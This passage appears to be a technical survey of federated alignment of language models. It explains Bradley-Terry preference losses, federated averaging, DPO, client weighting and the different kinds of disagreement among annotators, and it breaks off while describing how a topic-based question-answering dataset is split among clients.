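# Federated alignment of language models to annotators who disagree

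## Preference learning and federated learning: the background

Federated alignment trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses while keeping those judgments on the machines where people made them, such as phones or hospital servers. It combines preference learning, which turns choices between responses into a training signal, with federated learning, which trains one model across many machines without gathering their data in one place. Both make assumptions that start to matter when the people giving the judgments want different things from the model.

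### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that has only been pretrained predicts likely text, and the likely continuation of a question isn't always a useful answer. The usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, developers collect comparisons, in each of which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Second, they fit a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, so that the preferred responses tend to score higher. Third, they train the language model to write responses that score well under the reward model.

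The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on answers that people had written, which they count as the first of their three steps. They then had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. For the last step they used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, because optimizing too hard for the reward produces responses that score well without being good. On their test prompts, annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

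The second step needs a rule that links rewards, which nobody observes, to choices, which annotators do report. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. The probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. The difference in reward is the log odds that an annotator will choose A. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the annotators' labels most probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same rule but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

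The formula allows for disagreement, but only as chance. If A scores 1 higher than B, about 27% of labels should favor B, and the model assigns that same probability to every annotator because it has no term for who the annotator is. This simplification was tolerable for InstructGPT. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the annotators and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But the contractors had passed a screening test, worked from the same detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model follows the preferences of "a specific group of people". These accuracy and agreement figures are weak evidence about annotators who have not been screened or instructed.

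### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They worked at Google and had phones in mind: what people type and photograph makes good training data, and much of it is private. In their scheme the participating devices are clients, and a central server coordinates them. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), goes like this:

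1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data for a number of gradient steps.
3. Each sends the changed parameters back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the copies, weighting each by the size of the client's dataset, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

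If three clients take part with 100, 300 and 600 comparisons, their copies get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When the data are preferences rather than photographs, this weighting gives someone who makes six times as many comparisons six times the say in what the model learns.

Suppose every client takes part and takes exactly one gradient step on all its data. With w for the shared parameters, η for the step size, gₖ for client k's gradient and nₖ/n for its share of the data, the server's average is

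Σ (nₖ/n)(w − ηgₖ) = w − η Σ (nₖ/n)gₖ

and the right-hand side is precisely the step that a single machine would take if it held everyone's data. So federated averaging aims at the pooled objective, the weighted sum of all clients' losses. With several local steps the equality breaks, and the copies wander toward their own clients' optima (client drift). McMahan and colleagues accepted that because communication was their bottleneck. They reckoned with upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, from phones that join in only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronized gradient descent.

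Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The broadcast at the start of each round provides that common starting point.

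Partial participation, the random draw in the first step, is for efficiency, since McMahan and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding more clients to a round. Later experiments with preference data also use it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, draw 2 of 5 clients per round in one alignment test. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, draw 5 of 53 in one task and 10 of 200 in another. Each round's average therefore depends on which few clients were drawn.

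Language models are hard to train this way because of their size. The base model in OpenFedLLM has 6,738 million parameters. At two bytes each, that is about 13.5 GB, which takes nearly four hours to upload at 1 MB per second, every round. Adapters avoid most of this uploading. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) calculate the saving for one matrix. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while the two factors at rank 8 together have 12,288, about 2% as many. Across their whole model, Ye and colleagues train and send 4.194 million parameters per round, or 0.06% of the total. At the same precision and upload speed, that is about 8 MB and takes about eight seconds.

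The adapters' total size grows with their rank and with the number of matrices that get one. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, mention hundreds of megabytes per round for models of about seven billion parameters, which is more practical for a hospital than for a phone. Adapters mostly reduce the amount of data sent. The client must still hold and run the frozen model, and Ye and colleagues ran their alignment experiments on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip.

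### Why preference data might stay local

A label is a single bit, but it comes with the prompt and both responses. Jiang and colleagues note that a clinician's rating of a model's answer to a diagnostic question may be linked to a patient's health information, and that a lawyer's judgment of a statutory interpretation may reflect privileged deliberation. Even a rating of political commentary reveals something about the rater.

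Data-protection law is another consideration, described here as machine-learning researchers interpret it. Jiang and colleagues cite two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): data minimization, which limits collection to what a stated purpose requires, and purpose limitation, under which data gathered to improve a product might not be usable for alignment training. They also cite HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, for health care in the United States. Wu and colleagues argue that collecting users' prompts and preferences for training without explicit consent may violate the GDPR and California's privacy act. Jiang and colleagues concede that compliance depends on the jurisdiction and on details such as consent and de-identification, but they still call federated training "architecturally compliant", which is hard to reconcile with that concession. Federated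 training avoids transferring the original data, but model updates computed from the data still leave the client and can reveal information about the people the data came from.

Institutions also have reasons to keep data local. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, mention intellectual property and competitive advantage, and Ye and colleagues mention sites that lack a network connection. Wu and colleagues doubt that hired annotators can stand in for the people who end up using the model, because the two groups' preferences may differ. These barriers therefore matter, since the users' own comparisons are on private devices.

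### Clients and annotators

An annotator is a person who says which of two responses is better. A client is a device or institution that keeps its own preference data and trains locally. A phone with one user is a client with a single annotator. Wu and colleagues describe this case, in which the user asks a model questions and picks one of two responses to each, and the phone trains on the picks.

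A hospital may be a single client, but dozens of clinicians may rate responses there, and they may disagree. One might prefer the answer that sends the patient straight to the emergency department, while a colleague prefers the one that explains what to watch for at home. The hospital trains on both labels and uploads one update, so the central server receives a compromise that doesn't reveal the disagreement. Hospitals in a network could therefore look quite similar to the server even if the staff within each one were evenly divided.

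Experiments differ in what a client represents, often with little comment. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, use summaries of Reddit posts with 34 clients, each a real annotator. Wu and colleagues likewise split summarization data by worker. Their 200 question-answering clients, however, are portions of a public dataset in which the "preferred" answer is the one that got more likes, so each label already combines many people's judgments. In *PluralLLM* (2025), each client is a group of people.

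### The problem

Standard reward-model training assumes that one reward function underlies all the labels, and federated training scatters the labels that contradict this assumption across devices. Suppose two phone users see the same pair of responses, and one picks the brief answer while the other picks the detailed one. No single reward function can make both labels likely. In a central database, a developer could find the conflict by sorting on the prompt, but here the labels sit on different phones, neither phone holds inconsistent data, and the server receives only parameters. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary data heterogeneity, in which clients see different inputs but would agree on the label if they saw the same one. When the labels conflict, there is no common answer to find, yet *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized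 User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual federated objective still assumes a consensus and averages out the conflict. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) explicitly raises the possibility that the resulting evaluator is wrong for every client.

### A short chronology

Work combining preference learning with federated learning is recent. In February 2024 Ye and colleagues released OpenFedLLM, a framework that included federated DPO. They chose DPO because it avoids both the extra training stage of a separate reward model and the instability of reinforcement learning, which makes training hard to debug or restart across many clients. They listed heterogeneous preferences among the problems for future work.

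In July 2024, Wu and colleagues used federated learning to train a binary selector instead of the language model itself. The clients train this selector, a model that compares two responses and outputs which is better. The server then uses the shared selector to label new pairs and trains the language model on them. One of their two methods, FedBiscuit, also groups clients with similar preferences. FedRLHF followed in December 2024. Each client keeps its feedback and reward function, runs reinforcement learning locally, and shares only the changes to its model. Fan and colleagues tested FedRLHF on two film datasets, MovieLens and IMDb.

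From 2025 on, the main subject was the differences between people. PluralLLM (March 2025) trains predictors of each group's preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025) builds on it. The server sends responses to the groups, and each group returns its own rewards. How to combine those rewards is the open question. In March 2026, Zhu, Yi and colleagues proposed a personalized federated DPO in *FedPDPO*. In May, Jiang (2026) claimed the first convergence analysis of DPO in distributed settings in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, and Koo and colleagues gave each client a hidden variable that stands for its preferences. In August, Kim and colleagues questioned whether clients should be grouped. In their experiments, one shared starting model, tuned briefly on each client, beat separate models for each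 group as long as the groups were of equal size. In the latest method, published by Jiang and Sarkar in October 2026, every client keeps a private adapter on top of a shared base model. They tested it on a model of about 82 million parameters, with five clients holding 120 comparisons each.

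## The loss on a single comparison, and how it relates to reward-model training

An annotator's label reaches the model through a single number, the loss on that comparison. Say the annotator preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻ for the prompt x, and write m for the reward margin, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Under the Bradley-Terry model this label has probability σ(m). Training should make all the labels together as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per comparison, and minus its logarithm is a sum. Each comparison adds

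ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

to that sum. This is the per-sample likelihood loss.

The logarithm in the loss is uncontroversial, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that minus the log-likelihood isn't a usable loss until someone has chosen a model of how preferences arise from rewards. In the study, people compared short stretches of an agent's behavior in a grid world. A model in which people judge how far the agent fell short of its best decisions predicted their choices better than the usual model, in which people add up the rewards the agent collected. Both models used the logistic function and differed only in its input. A reward model for text scores the whole response at once, so the choice between these two inputs doesn't arise, but how scores lead to choices is still an assumption.

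How hard does one comparison push? The derivative of ℓ with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), so the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−(1 − σ(m)) · (∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻))

A gradient step raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other response's. The gradient weight, 1 − σ(m), sets the strength of this change and equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label.

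| Margin m | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A comparison that the model gets wrong by 2 has about seven times the weight of one that it gets right by 2. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits how hard a badly mispredicted label can pull on the margin. It also never reaches 0, so a label that nothing contradicts keeps widening the margin. If a second annotator gives the same pair the opposite label, then at m = 2 the label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up with weight 0.119, and the other label pushes it down with weight 0.881. The margin settles at a value that depends on how many labels of each kind there are.

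### When federated training is ordinary reward-model training

A developer who holds all n comparisons in one place minimizes their average loss, L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ). In a federated system, client k holds nₖ of them and can compute only its own average, Lₖ, which is (1/nₖ) times the sum of its own losses. Weight each client by its share of the data, and nₖ cancels:

Σ (nₖ/n) Lₖ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ) = L

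The pooled objective is then exactly the centralized negative log-likelihood divided by n. McMahan and colleagues rewrite any loss that is a sum over examples in this way, and the result doesn't depend on which client holds which example. L would be the same function even if every annotator who likes brief answers were on one client and every annotator who likes long ones were on another.

The training steps also match if every client takes part and takes one gradient step on all its comparisons, as the derivation of federated averaging showed. Repeating such rounds produces the same reward model as centralized training from the same starting point, apart from rounding error. This also holds with adapters, provided both procedures train the same adapter parameters. Any difficulty that contradictory labels cause for a centralized reward model therefore arises equally in federated training,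 and moving the data back to one server would not remove it.

Real systems depart from these conditions in several ways:

- **Equal client weights.** Unless all clients hold the same number of comparisons, equal weights replace L with a different objective, and even perfect optimization then leads to a different model.
- **Several local steps.** These cause client drift.
- **Partial participation.** Jiang's convergence bound for federated DPO has error terms that extra rounds don't remove at a fixed step size, and two of them shrink as more clients join each round.

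The equality also depends on the optimizer. Wu and colleagues use AdamW on the clients, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Averaging the clients' steps after rescaling gives a different result from averaging first, so the equality fails even when every client participates and takes only one local step.

Reward models with similar accuracy can have very different losses on the comparisons they get wrong. Kim and colleagues trained one reward model centrally on pooled data and another by federated averaging, with the same number of updates, on simulated comparisons from four equally large groups with opposing tastes. Both models ended at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, but the centralized model was far more confident in its mistakes. On the test comparisons that each model got wrong, the average margin was −15.77 for the centralized model and −2.34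 for the federated one. A comparison at the first margin has a loss of about 15.8, and one at the second has a loss of about 2.4.

### Client weights decide who counts

Suppose one client holds 900 comparisons and another holds 100. Weighting the clients by size gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so each of the 1,000 comparisons counts for 1/1,000 of the objective. Weighting them equally, at 0.5 each, gives both clients the same total influence. A comparison on the larger client then counts for 1/1,800 and one on the smaller client for 1/200, nine times as much.

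Suppose the larger client always prefers the brief response, the smaller one always prefers the detailed response, and the model starts with no preference, at m = 0. Each label then pushes with weight 0.5. The net push toward brevity is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 if clients are weighted by size, and zero if they are weighted equally.

Neither scheme reliably gives each person equal influence. The larger client might be a clinic where 30 people made 30 comparisons each, and the smaller one a single user who made 100. Weighting the clients equally gives that user as much influence as the whole clinic, while weighting them by number of comparisons still gives the user more than three times the influence of any one clinician.

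Papers weight clients differently, often without discussing the choice. Koo and colleagues write the standard federated objective as a plain sum of the clients' average losses, which weights all clients equally. Wu and colleagues require only that the weights add up to 1. In their summarization data the choice would matter a great deal, because the 53 clients hold between 1 and 12,985 of the 92,858 comparisons. If clients are weighted by size, the largest accounts for 14% of the objective and the smallest for about 0.001%. If they are weighted equally, each accounts for 1.9%, so the smallest client's only comparison counts as much as all 12,985 of the largest client's.

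The effective weights may also differ from the stated ones. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proves that federated averaging converges to a mismatched objective when clients take different numbers of local steps. When steps are small, a client that takes more of them moves its copy of the model further. If both clients in the example make one pass over their data in batches of 10, the larger takes 90 steps and the smaller takes 10. With size weights, their influence on the average is roughly 0.9 × 90 to 0.1 × 10, or 81 to 1. With equal weights it is 9 to 1, so a server that switched to equal weights to protect the smaller client would in effect still be weighting by size. Wu and colleagues avoid this by having every client take 30 steps, although a client with a single comparison then trains on it repeatedly.

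Drawing clients at random also complicates the weighting. If the server draws one of the two clients per round and rescales the weights to add up to 1, the drawn client gets a weight of 1 whatever its size, and over many rounds the two count equally. Wu and colleagues keep the original weights and multiply them by the ratio of all clients to drawn clients. This gives the right average in expectation, but large errors in single rounds when sizes are this unequal. The ratio here is 2, so the server would multiply the larger client's parameters by 1.8 in one round and the smaller client's by 0.2 in another. Equal client weights prevent these swings. So does the rule in FedBiscuit, their method with several selectors, which leaves the absent clients' weight on the old parameters.

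There is some evidence that equal weights help, but it comes from image classification. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports that on a dataset of pet photographs, equal weights raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points over size weights, with a gain in all ten repetitions. UPGrad, a more elaborate rule that accounts for conflicts between clients' updates, gained only 0.52 points. Equal weighting was a small change, raising the share of weight held by the smaller half of the clients from 43.4% under federated averaging to 50%. The result doesn't transfer easily to preferences, because a pet photograph has a correct label that better weights help the model find. When preferences conflict, the weights help determine which answer the model learns to treat as better, and test accuracy depends on whose labels are in the test set.

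Privacy is another reason for equal weights. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that unequal weights can increase one client's influence on the result, which makes it harder to guarantee differential privacy, a formal limit on that influence. The paper leaves open whether equal weights alone make training fairer to clients with little data.

### Three ways to produce the margin

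The loss needs a margin, and methods differ in the network that supplies it.

| Method | What the network outputs | Margin m | Can it represent cyclic preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | One score per response | r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) | No |
| Binary selector | Two scores for the pair, one for "A" and one for "B" | Score of the preferred option minus score of the other | Yes |
| DPO | A probability for each response | Difference of two log-probability ratios, times β | No |

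**Scalar reward.** The network reads the prompt with one response and outputs a score, then does the same for the other response. Wu and colleagues object that training must keep two computation graphs, the records of intermediate results from which a program calculates gradients. The weight 1 − σ(m) in the gradient formula above depends on both scores, so the program cannot finish the gradient for one response before it has scored the other, and the usual implementation keeps both graphs in memory. A program could instead compute both scores first without saving either graph, then process the responses one at a time using the known weight. This saves memory but requires extra passes through the network, which may be no better on a phone.

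Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. This is harmless when all clients train one shared model, but it matters when they train separate ones. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each client of an image-and-text system fits its own reward model with the pairwise loss. A score of 3 from one client may not mean the same as a 3 from another, so each client subtracts its average score and divides by the standard deviation before replying to the server. This puts the scores on a common scale overall, but it cannot remove an offset that varies between prompts, and it hides how strong a client's preferences were.

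Wu and colleagues' binary selector takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a score for "A" and a score for "B". The usual softmax over these scores gives "A" the probability σ(s), where s is the score for "A" minus the score for "B". The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct option's probability, which is −log σ(s) when "A" is correct and −log σ(−s) when "B" is. This is the same form as the earlier loss, with s or −s in place of m.

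The difference is that s is a function of an ordered pair. Swapping two responses in a scalar reward model flips the sign of the margin automatically. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this antisymmetry and notes that a classifier has to learn it. Wu and colleagues therefore train on every comparison twice, once with the preferred response as "A" and once with it as "B":

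½ [−log σ(s(x, y⁺, y⁻)) − log σ(−s(x, y⁻, y⁺))]

This removes any benefit from always answering "A", but their claim that it eliminates position effects is too strong, because the trained selector may still pick a different response for some pairs when the order changes. When they later use the selector to label new pairs, they query each pair in only one order.

The savings are also less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes) and each of two responses has 50. Scalar training holds intermediate results for 2 × 350 = 700 tokens at once. The selector processes the prompt once for both responses, so it holds results for only 400 tokens, which reduces peak memory. But it processes each comparison in both orders, for a total of 800 tokens, compared with 700 for scalar training.

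A selector can also represent preferences that no scalar reward can. With scalar rewards, margins add up: if a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 1, then a beats c by 2. Under Bradley-Terry, these margins give win probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. Margins around a cycle must sum to zero, so no scalar reward can represent a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example and compares the model's n − 1 free parameters with the n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities among n items. For nine responses, that is 8 parameters and 36 probabilities.

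Cycles can appear even when every annotator is consistent. If three people rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A selector trained on their pooled labels can learn all three majorities, because it learns a separate answer for each pair.

The selector reduces to Bradley-Terry when its output is a difference of two separate scores, s(x, a, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b), for every pair. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) tests this restriction on simulated preferences that combine a score difference with a term specific to each pair. A network restricted to score differences fails when the pair term dominates, but it reaches accuracy similar to that of a more flexible network when the term is zero. The flexible network outputs f(a, b) − f(b, a), which guarantees antisymmetry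 and still allows cycles. A federated selector could do the same, but it would need two passes per pair.

The value of this flexibility depends on the next stage. Wu and colleagues use the selector's labels to train a language model with DPO, which, like a scalar reward, cannot represent cyclic preferences.

**Direct preference optimization.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the last step of RLHF, which maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. For any reward function, the best language model π under this objective has a known form:

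π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The margin that is left contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute, and the loss becomes

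ℓ_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

This is the per-sample loss used to train a reward model, with the language model in place of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-probability ratio can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt and that the loss could not determine anyway.

Training begins with π equal to π_ref, so every comparison on every client has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.139, and the loss has fallen only to 0.626. A margin of 2 would require the ratio of the two probabilities to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Because the probability of a response is a product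 over all its tokens, small changes per token can multiply to a factor this large. Still, β strongly affects how much the probabilities must change to reach a given margin. Clients that used different values of β, or different reference models, would be fitting different rewards with the same formula.

Ye and colleagues describe federated DPO as lowering the loss on the preferred response while raising it on the other. But the formula depends only on the difference between the two, so both responses can become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one falls further. The gradient weight is again 1 − σ(m), now multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

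### What the loss assumes about annotators

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry loss: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and labels are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. A selector drops the transitivity assumption but keeps the independence assumption, because its loss is also a sum with one term per comparison.

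Independence here means that once the rewards are known, one label carries no information about the next. This fails when annotators have stable tastes that differ. Suppose half of all annotators always pick the brief response and half always pick the detailed one. The best shared reward has a margin of 0, which gives each response a probability of one half and matches the overall split in the labels. But it also implies that a randomly chosen annotator picks the brief response ten times out of ten with probability 1/1,024, when the true probability is one half. The loss does not reflect this error, because it has the same value whether ten labels came from one person or from ten.

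Labels can also depend on one another because they come from the same ranking. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but these are not separate judgments, since a ranking that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c.

Removing the assumption that one function r(x, y) scores responses for everybody takes one more argument, the annotator a:

P(a prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺, a) − r(x, y⁻, a) )

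The reward r(x, y, a) must include an interaction between the annotator a and the response y. If it were only r(x, y) plus a constant for each annotator, the constant would cancel when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so it makes no difference that one annotator is generous and another harsh. The interaction must capture differences in preference, such as brevity raising the reward for one person and lowering it for another.

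Koo and colleagues put their version of the term into a selector. Each client has a hidden vector z, which a small network turns into an adjustment to the scores for "A" and "B". As they write the formula, the adjustment depends only on z, not on the two responses, so a fixed z shifts the odds of "A" by the same amount on every pair. That represents a preference for a position rather than for a kind of answer. z can represent a preference for brevity only if it varies with the pair. Their encoder computes z from differences between chosen and rejected responses, but it can't do this for a new pair because the annotator hasn't chosen yet.

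Mixtures of several Bradley-Terry models allow for hidden types of annotator, but Fang and colleagues call them notoriously difficult to analyze. They leave effects of the individual judge out of most of their survey because much of the statistical theory is still missing. Federated training has a practical advantage when each client is a phone with a single user. The phone already keeps that person's labels together, so a term for the client is also a term for the annotator. A hospital combines labels from several clinicians, so a client term can represent only what they have in common.

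## Ways in which clients' preference data differ

Papers on federated alignment use the word "heterogeneity" for several things that have little to do with one another. Wu and colleagues call client preferences heterogeneous because both the instructions and the preferences vary between clients. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *FedLLM-Bench*, a benchmark for federated training of language models, even count it as a difference in preference when users ask for different kinds of things. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* uses the term for any difference between clients in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. That joint distribution has two factors:

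P_k(pair, label) = q_k(pair) · p_k(label | pair)

Here, a pair is a prompt with two responses, q_k is how often client k sees a given pair, and p_k is the probability of each label given that pair. Clients can differ in either q_k or p_k, and a shared reward model can handle differences in q_k much better than differences in p_k.

### Four kinds of difference

**Different prompts with the same judgments.** One client asks about cooking and another about tax law, but each would agree with the other's labels, so only q_k differs. A single reward function can fit every client's labels, because it takes the prompt as input and can score recipes by one standard and tax advice by another. Training may still take longer, because the local copies drift apart between rounds.

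**Opposite labels on the same pair.** Here p_k differs between clients. If one client prefers response a and another prefers b, no single reward function can give both labels a probability above one half. The clients need not have seen the same pair, as long as they would disagree if they did. In a milder case, both clients prefer a, but one does so nine times out of ten and the other six times out of ten. One reward function can rank the responses correctly for both, but matching the first client's preferences requires a reward margin of 2.2, and matching the second's requires 0.4.

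**Random labelling error.** Annotators sometimes prefer response a but click b by mistake. One reward function can still fit everyone's actual preferences. If an annotator flips each label with probability ε, a true preference probability p appears in the labels as (1 − 2ε)p + ε. With 10% errors, 0.95 becomes 0.86 and the log-odds margin shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, but the responses keep their order as long as ε is below one half.

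Not all disagreement is error of this kind. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. Error can be distinguished from a difference in taste by comparing two annotators' labels on many examples, but not on just one. Two annotators with the same firm tastes who each err independently on 10% of examples would differ on 18% of them, and two with opposite tastes would differ on 82%.

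**Unequal amounts.** Some clients hold more comparisons than others, and some groups of like-minded clients have more members. Whether one reward function can fit everyone depends on whether the clients agree, not on these amounts. When they disagree, the amounts help determine whose labels it fits. Weighting clients equally doesn't correct for group size, so 30 clients who want simple explanations still outweigh 10 who want technical ones.

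### Cases that don't fit neatly

If two people share a phone equally, and one likes brief answers while the other likes detailed ones, that client's data will contain opposite labels that look much like coin flips. Even a model trained for this phone alone cannot satisfy both people. But if one person asks only about homework and the other only about mortgages, the prompt shows who is asking. A single reward function can then fit both people, and from the server's side the phone looks like one client with varied interests.

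A rater who changes their mind also produces opposite labels on the same pair. No function of prompt and response can fit both labels, though one that also took the date as input could. A change of mind differs from random error in its timing, because the old labels come before some date and the new ones after it, whereas random error would scatter the contradictions over the whole period. In the design by Wu and colleagues, clients' preference data stay fixed throughout training, so a selector would keep learning from judgments the rater has since abandoned.

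Disagreements are even harder to classify when two raters share values but differ on facts. Suppose two doctors both want the safest advice, but one wrongly believes that two drugs interact. They label the same pair in opposite ways, so by the definition above their preferences conflict. The mistaken doctor would repeat the error on every question about those drugs, and checking a reference book would correct it, so the conflict is neither random error nor a difference in taste. Xu and colleagues trace errors to carelessness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults, and legitimate variation to ambiguity and subjectivity. A sincere false belief fits neither description well. This matters in practice because a model personalized for the mistaken doctor would learn the mistake.

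Xu and colleagues also mention annotators who have no preference between two responses. If these annotators must choose, their labels are random, and a margin of 0 describes them perfectly. The same margin fits two equally large groups with firm, opposite views.

### Clients that are real people

The table shows how the main experiments divide their data.

| Dataset | What one client is | Number of clients | Main differences between clients |
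|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | A hired annotator | 53 or 34 | Individual judgment, amount of data |
| Fed-ChatbotPA | A chatbot user | 747 | Prompts, individual judgment, amount of data |
| SHP questions and answers | A random mix of topics | 200 | Prompts |
| HH-RLHF | A criterion: helpfulness or harmlessness | 10, 50 or 100 | Criterion, prompts |
| Synthetic styles | A simulated person with two fixed tastes | 40 | Opposite preferences |
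| GlobalOpinionQA, OpinionQA | A country or a demographic group | One per group | Distribution of opinions |

The TL;DR data contain Reddit posts, pairs of summaries and hired workers' choices between them. Each label carries a worker ID, so researchers can treat every worker as a client. The number of clients depends on how they filter the data. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, count 53 workers in the training split, 63 in the test split and 40 in both. Wu and colleagues use the 53. Kim and colleagues keep only the 34 who appear in the training split and both validation splits with at least 100 comparisons each, for a total of 144,502 comparisons. This removes the workers with very few comparisons, who make client sizes so unequal in Wu and colleagues' version.

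Kim and colleagues describe the workers' preferences in the dataset as genuinely heterogeneous, but Wu and colleagues consider heterogeneity unimportant here because the workers met from time to time to reach a consensus. However, they don't measure the disagreement, and they mention the meetings to explain why grouping clients mostly failed to help on this task.

Shashidhar and colleagues looked for groups directly, though without federated training. They trained a reward model together with an embedding for each worker, a short list of numbers meant to capture that worker's tastes, and compared the embeddings. For 21 workers with eight numbers each, the similarities they highlight range from 0.80 to −0.88, on a scale from 1 to −1. Values this extreme would not be surprising among the 210 possible pairs of workers even if the embeddings were random. With two groups and embeddings of 16 numbers,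 the separate reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three results are so close to guessing that they reveal little about the workers' tastes.

Fed-ChatbotPA is closer to the case of one user per phone. Ye and colleagues built it from Chatbot Arena, where people type their own prompts and pick the better of two answers. They kept the 747 users with at least five comparisons, who made 9,508 in total, or about 13 each. To verify that users have different preferences, they plotted how often each one chose the longer answer. Most did so more than half the time, but the share varies widely between users.

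Much of that variation could be chance. Suppose every user had the same 60% probability of choosing the longer answer. For a user with 13 comparisons, the observed share would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 13), or about 14 percentage points, so shares from 33% to 87% would be unremarkable. Many users have fewer than 10 comparisons, and their shares would vary even more. Users also write their own prompts, so someone who often picks long answers may be asking for essays. The dataset probably contains real differences in taste, but this plot can't separate them from the effects of different prompts and small samples.

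### Clients that are mixtures of topics

Each comparison in the SHP dataset consists of a Reddit question and two answers, and the answer with more likes is the preferred one. Wu and colleagues divide the 260,814 comparisons among 200 clients by topic, using 18 topics and a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3.

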